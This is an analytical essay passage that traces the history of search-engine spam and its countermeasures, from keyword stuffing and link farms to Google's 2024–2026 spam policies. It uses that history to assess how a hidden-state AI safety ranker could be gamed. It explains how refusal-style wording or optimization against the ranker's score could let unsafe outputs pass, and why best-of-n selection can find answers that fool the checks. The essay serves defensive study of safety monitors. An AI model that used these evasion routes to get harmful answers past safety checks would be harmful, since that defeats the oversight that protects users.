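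Estimates of how much of the web is spam range from 6% to 22%. They vary partly because some researchers counted pages and others counted whole sites, and partly because people disagree about what spam is. In two studies that Castillo and Davison cite, agreement between human assessors was 0.45 and 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In random samples by Ntoulas and colleagues, 70% of .biz pages were spam, compared with 20% of .com pages. Castillo and Davison expect a higher share of spam among top search results, because spammers aim for those positions.

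### Word counts and keyword stuffing

Early search engines such as AltaVista and Lycos relied mainly on the words in a page and its address. One standard formula adds up a product for every search term *t* that appears on the page:

score = Σ TF(*t*) × IDF(*t*)

Term frequency (TF) is the share of the page's words that are the search term. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is the logarithm of the ratio of the total number of pages to the number that contain the term, so rare words count for more.

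Suppose one page in 1,000 contains the word "laptop", which gives an IDF of about 6.9. A 200-word page that uses the word four times has a TF of 0.02 and scores 0.14. If the author uses the word 40 times without changing the page's length, the score rises to 1.38. The author has complete control over TF but can't do much about IDF, because the web is so large.

Raising the count in this way is called *keyword stuffing*, or term spamming in the laboratory studies. Some site owners hid the extra words by giving them the same color as the background. Others put them in meta tags, which describe a page to software and are normally hidden from visitors. Spammers abused these tags so heavily that search engines gave the tags little or no weight. That removed the incentive to stuff them, but honest authors also lost a way to describe their pages.

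Another fix was to look for pages with unusual statistics. Ntoulas and colleagues found that many spam pages had too many words in the title, unusually long words and a lot of repetition. Their classifier detected 86.2% of spam pages and correctly passed 97.8% of the others. They estimated that 13.8% of English-language pages were spam. At those rates, the classifier would flag about 119 spam pages and 19 legitimate ones in every 1,000 pages, so about one flagged page in seven would be legitimate.

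### Links and link farms

In 1998 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, introduced PageRank, a score that depends on which other pages link to a page. If links are recommendations, the score should measure how highly other authors regard the page, and recommendations from highly regarded pages should count for more. In one common version,

PR(*p*) = 0.15 + 0.85 × [PR(*q*₁)/L(*q*₁) + PR(*q*₂)/L(*q*₂) + …]

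Here *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on are the pages that link to page *p*, and L(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*. Every page starts with 0.15 and splits 85% of its score equally among its links. If every page has at least one link, the average score is 1.

If a respected page has a score of 50 and links to 20 pages, an honest page with no other incoming links would score 2.3 (0.15 + 0.85 × 50/20). A spammer's page with no incoming links scores 0.15. If the spammer creates 100 empty pages, each with a single link to that page, each empty page scores only 0.15, but together they raise the target's score to 12.9 (0.15 + 0.85 × 100 × 0.15). If the target links back to those 100 pages and to no others, its score rises to 46.5 because the pages pass score back and forth.

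A group of pages like this is a *link farm*. It works because every page gets a baseline score of 0.15, so anyone who can easily create pages can create score. PageRank relied on links being the honest opinions of independent authors, which became less true once links were valuable.

Eiron and colleagues ranked 100 million pages by PageRank and found that 11 of the top 20 had got there through link manipulation. That share is far higher than any of the estimates for the web as a whole, so a score's errors can be concentrated among its highest values. Even links from real authors could mislead search engines. During the 2004 US presidential election, bloggers and other web authors coordinated their links so that several search engines returned George W. Bush's home page first for "miserable failure".

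### Trust from vetted sites

TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed in 2004, uses nearly the same arithmetic as PageRank, but only a set of reliable sites chosen by human reviewers gets a starting score. Trust then spreads from those sites through links.

In the example above, the 100 empty pages would each start with 0 instead of 0.15, so the farm would add nothing to the target's score. If a trusted site linked to the target, the farm could still multiply that trust by circulating it, but only by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 0.85²), or about 3.6, whether the farm had 100 pages or a million. The spammer therefore has to get links from real sites.

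Spammers left links in forum comments and on wikis that anyone could edit. They also bought expired domain names that other sites still linked to because of their earlier, respectable use. Some broke into other people's sites. In 2006, according to Spirin and Han, someone hijacked a website for prospective computer science students and filled it with links to pornography.

TrustRank disadvantages honest sites that are new or isolated. A site gets no trust, however good it is, if no chain of links leads to it from the vetted sites. This is especially likely for sites in languages or on subjects that the reviewers know poorly.

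### Panda and Penguin

By about 2010, many sites were publishing large numbers of shallow articles on whatever people searched for. The pages on these *content farms* matched the queries and looked like ordinary articles, so the sites didn't need hidden text or fake links. In February 2011 Google released an update, later named Panda, meant to estimate quality more directly. Google's engineers had asked human raters questions about sites, such as whether they would trust the information, and used the answers to develop an automatic classifier.

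The developers of a safety ranker do much the same when they collect labels and train a probe on them, and they face the same difficulty. Readers may trust long, neatly formatted articles signed by an expert, but a publisher can add length, formatting and a named author without adding expertise. Panda also affected whole sites, so a site with many weak pages could lose traffic even to its good pages. Google advised owners to improve or remove the weak ones.

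Penguin followed in April 2012 and demoted sites that appeared to have manipulated their links. This created a problem for honest owners, who can't control who links to them. A site could suffer for links that a former consultant had bought, and owners worried that competitors would point bad links at them. Later that year, Google gave owners a tool to ask it to ignore particular links. In 2016 it changed Penguin to mostly discount bad links instead of demoting the whole site. Discounting is a weaker deterrent, but it gives competitors much less to gain from planting bad links.

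### A year of product searches

Search companies publish little about how well these repairs work. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the results from outside. The researchers ran 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results, and saved the top 20 results for each. They did this first in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023.

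The researchers looked for *affiliate links*, which pay a page's owner a commission when a reader clicks or buys. Honest reviewers may use them too, but they give publishers a reason to mass-produce reviews. For comparison, the researchers ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a search engine for research that ranks pages with an older word-based formula, and examined a large sample of popular web pages. They also classified the sites that appeared most often.

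| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links | Frequent sites classified as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Startpage (Google) | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |
| Web sample | 2.35% | Not measured |

Much of the gap between the search results and the web sample has an innocent explanation, since people who search for the "best" product want reviews, and reviews often contain affiliate links. ChatNoir, which uses a simple ranker, returned less spam than the commercial search engines. One explanation Bevendorff and colleagues consider is that spammers optimize for Google and Bing and have no reason to optimize for ChatNoir. But ChatNoir also found fewer reviews of any kind and searched a smaller collection of popular pages, so the result doesn't show that its formula is more robust. Still, a score can easily look safer than it is when nobody is trying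 to exploit it, and no one has yet had much reason to exploit a hidden-state safety ranker.

Pages ranked nearer the top had more affiliate links on average, and the correlation between rank and the average number of links was almost perfect. But the number of links was a poor predictor of any single page's rank.

Google made 11 substantial updates to its ranking during the study. Spam sites often vanished within two weeks of an update, and the number of affiliate links in the results fell. Most of this benefit was temporary, because affiliate pages slowly returned between updates. Google's results still ended the year with somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start, and Bing's improved substantially, though they started out worse. Over the same period, the text of the pages became more repetitive in all the search engines' results.

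### Mass-produced text and rented reputations

In March 2024 Google announced three new spam policies, described in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). One covers expired domains, such as a former medical site that now hosts casino pages. Another covers *scaled content abuse*, the mass production of pages mainly to manipulate rankings. Google already had a policy against automatically generated text, but it had become hard to tell whether a machine or a person had written a low-quality page. The new policy applies in either case if the pages' main purpose is to manipulate rankings. This protects honest authors who use AI tools, but purpose is harder to detect than automation.

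The third policy concerns *site reputation abuse*. Google generally presumes that a page is about as good as the other pages on its domain. This helps with new pages, about which there is little other evidence, but it also lets a respected site rent out its reputation. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* gives the example of a payday loan company that pays a trusted site to publish its pages.

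Google enforces this policy through *manual actions*, penalties that a human reviewer applies. Reviewers consider whether the pages match the rest of the site in design and quality, who takes responsibility for them, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. In Google's examples, a news site that hires a freelancer to write an original cooking section would probably not be penalized, even with affiliate links, while a business publication with an unsigned, copied article promoting CBD oils probably would be. Moving the pages to another part of the same domain doesn't let site owners escape a penalty and may count as attempted evasion, according to Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024).

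Publishers objected that the policy punished ordinary business. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are normal sources of income for news organizations, and that a manual action could remove them from search almost overnight. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on competition among large online platforms. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) reports that the Commission was concerned the policy affected a "common and legitimate way" for publishers to earn money. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said she wanted to ensure that publishers weren't losing important revenue (Berry, 2025, *EU launches Google probe over news site suppression claim*). Google called the investigation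 misguided and pointed out that a German court had dismissed a similar claim.

Since August 30, 2026, these manual actions have had no effect on results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate the rented section from the rest of the site so that it ranks independently over time, according to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). The penalties still apply elsewhere. A European Commission spokesman welcomed the change and said the old policy had "unfairly penalised publishers", according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*. The Commission plans to monitor the new arrangement, and breaking the law could cost Google up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

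The European version comes closer to repairing the score itself, because it removes the borrowed reputation without requiring a penalty on the section. A safety ranker could do something similar by scoring each passage of an answer separately, so that a cautious opening couldn't raise the score of the instructions after it. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built already locates harm within a conversation.

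### Competitions to win a ranking

On the web it is hard to tell why a page rose in the rankings, because the pages, the ranking formula and the competition all change at once. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, studied how writers behave under controlled conditions. Fifty-two students wrote short texts for 31 search queries and revised them over eight rounds, usually with five students competing on each query. They earned credit toward their course grade for ranking higher. The students didn't know the ranking formula, but after each round they saw how all the texts for their query had ranked.

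Students who lost tended to make their texts more like the previous winner's, raising or lowering how often they used a search term to bring it closer to the winner's frequency. Winning texts also became more repetitive over the rounds, although the organizers penalized keyword stuffing.

The researchers give a mathematical reason for copying the winner. Suppose each text is a point on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score rises to a single peak and then falls. If a text at 0.3 loses to one at 0.6, the peak must be above 0.3, so moving toward 0.6 might raise the score but moving below 0.3 can't. The losing text's writer can work this out from the ranking alone. The formula in the competition was more complicated, but the students behaved much as the theory predicts.

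The researchers then predicted new winners from how the texts had changed, without using the formula. In rounds where the previous winner lost, they identified the new winner about 75% of the time with their best method, compared with 24% for a random choice among the previous losers. Keeping a formula secret therefore gives limited protection when competitors can see which texts it ranks highest.

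Later competitions changed the number of queries or the kind of author. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) found that authors had more difficulty raising one text's rank for several queries at once when the ranker was a neural model than when it was an older type (it also proves that such a contest need not reach a stable outcome). For a safety ranker, though, the concern is a style that raises the score for any request, and an author who found one wouldn't have to satisfy several queries.

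In *RLRF* (2025), language models wrote the competing texts, and some of them had been trained on a ranker's feedback. These models' texts were more relevant than the others' at first, but by round 30 their advantage had shrunk because all the models had moved toward similar texts. Competition also led the models without this training to write more relevant texts. Imitation can therefore improve quality if the ranker mostly ranks good texts highly, but it would also spread the ranker's mistakes.

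The copying causes another problem even when the ranker is accurate. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* proves that ranking documents strictly by their estimated relevance can be worse than other methods once authors respond to the ranking. Raifer and colleagues explain that strict ranking can reduce the range of subjects that authors cover, and that a ranking with some randomness can do better. Wachi and colleagues used randomness for a different reason, to limit the damage from an imperfect score.

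### Writing for AI answer engines

Search engines increasingly answer questions with text that a language model composes from several web pages. This gives page owners a reason to influence which pages the model uses and what it takes from them. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues named trying to do so *generative engine optimization* in 2023. In their tests, changes such as adding quotations, statistics and citations made a page up to 40% more prominent in the generated answers, while keyword stuffing did little or nothing.

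The old trick failed, but writers can use quotations and statistics in a similar way. These often accompany careful work, but a writer can also add them to a careless page. A model that favors pages with these features may choose better pages until enough authors learn to add them. Similarly, the refusal wording in the safety ranker's training data often accompanies safe outputs, but it can also be added to unsafe ones.

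On May 15, 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also cover AI-generated answers in Search, including AI Overviews and AI Mode. PPC Land (2026) notes that the update added no new rules. Gizmodo reports that the definition of spam, which hadn't mentioned AI before, now mentions attempts to manipulate AI responses. Ordinary optimization is still legal and often useful, so Google has to distinguish helping a model understand a page from manipulating the model.

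### Which defenses a hidden-state ranker has

Links resisted manipulation longer than word counts did because other people had to make them. Search engines have since added other evidence that a page's author doesn't directly control, such as how visitors behave, though spammers can fake that too by generating clicks. A hidden-state ranker has no such outside evidence, because the model computes its hidden states entirely from the text of the prompt and the answer. In that respect, hidden states are more like word counts than links, although it is much harder to predict how a given word will change them. A developer who wanted to add outside evidence, such as an account's history, would have to get it from other parts of the system.

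Search companies also keep the details of their formulas secret. Castillo and Davison explain that if page authors knew which features had a high weight, they would optimize for those features and make them useless. A ranker's developer can keep its weights secret too, and chatbot users learn less from each attempt than the students did. Secrecy doesn't help when a developer trains a model on the ranker's scores, because the training process receives the scores directly.

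A ranker should be easier to change frequently than a search engine, because a small ranker trains quickly. But retraining requires examples of what the current version misses, and these are harder to get. Google asks users to report spam, and someone who wanted a good headphone review and got spam has a reason to report it, but someone who wanted a harmful answer and got one is unlikely to.

Penalties deter people who have something to lose. In 2006 Google temporarily removed BMW's German site from its index for using deceptive redirects, even though the site's content was legitimate and high-quality. A chatbot service can also suspend accounts, which makes repeated attempts harder. Suspensions don't prevent harmful answers that turn up through random sampling, because no one intended them and the model has no reputation at stake.

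Human review is too slow to apply to every answer. Google says it rarely reviews sites by hand under its site reputation policy. A search engine can protect later visitors by removing a page once a reviewer finds it, but an AI service can't take back dangerous instructions that a user has already read. Reviewers can still find the ranker's mistakes and supply examples for retraining.

Search engines offer another defense that would suit a ranker well. Svore and colleagues proposed checking the top results of a preliminary ranking for any whose statistics differ sharply from those of the other results for the same query. Castillo and Davison describe this second check as a last line of defense. A system that generates many answers could similarly give only the winner to a slower, more accurate judge, which would add one judgment per request. If the winner failed, the system should refuse to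 answer or start again with a safer prompt. It should not try the next-best answers until one passed, because that would be a search for an answer that fools both the ranker and the judge.

### How far the history applies

Search engines have in some ways had a harder task than a safety ranker would. The spam industry earns money from higher rankings, can keep trying for years, and gets more feedback than a chatbot user does. Most chatbot users also aren't seeking harmful answers. Ordinary users would therefore probably learn to exploit a safety ranker more slowly than spammers learned to exploit search engines. The history of web spam, like the laboratory attacks, is a better guide to what would happen if a model were trained against the ranker's score.

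The record is also incomplete. Search companies know the most about which defenses worked, but they publish little, and nobody can observe what search results would have been without them. Outside measurements depend on disputed definitions. Bevendorff and colleagues sometimes disagreed about whether a site was a magazine, a low-quality review site or outright spam, and Google and the European Commission disagreed about whether sponsored pages on a news site deserved a penalty. People may agree more easily that instructions for making a weapon are harmful, so some of this uncertainty might not apply to judging AI outputs.

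The biggest difference between the two systems is how much failure is acceptable. A search engine can still be useful when several of its top 20 results are poor, because people can skip them. A safety ranker returns one answer, and for the most severe harms an attacker may need only one success. An error rate of one in 1,000 would leave a search engine with almost no spam, but if a safety ranker returned dangerous answers at that rate and the attempts were independent, someone who made 500 attempts would have about a 39% chance of getting one.
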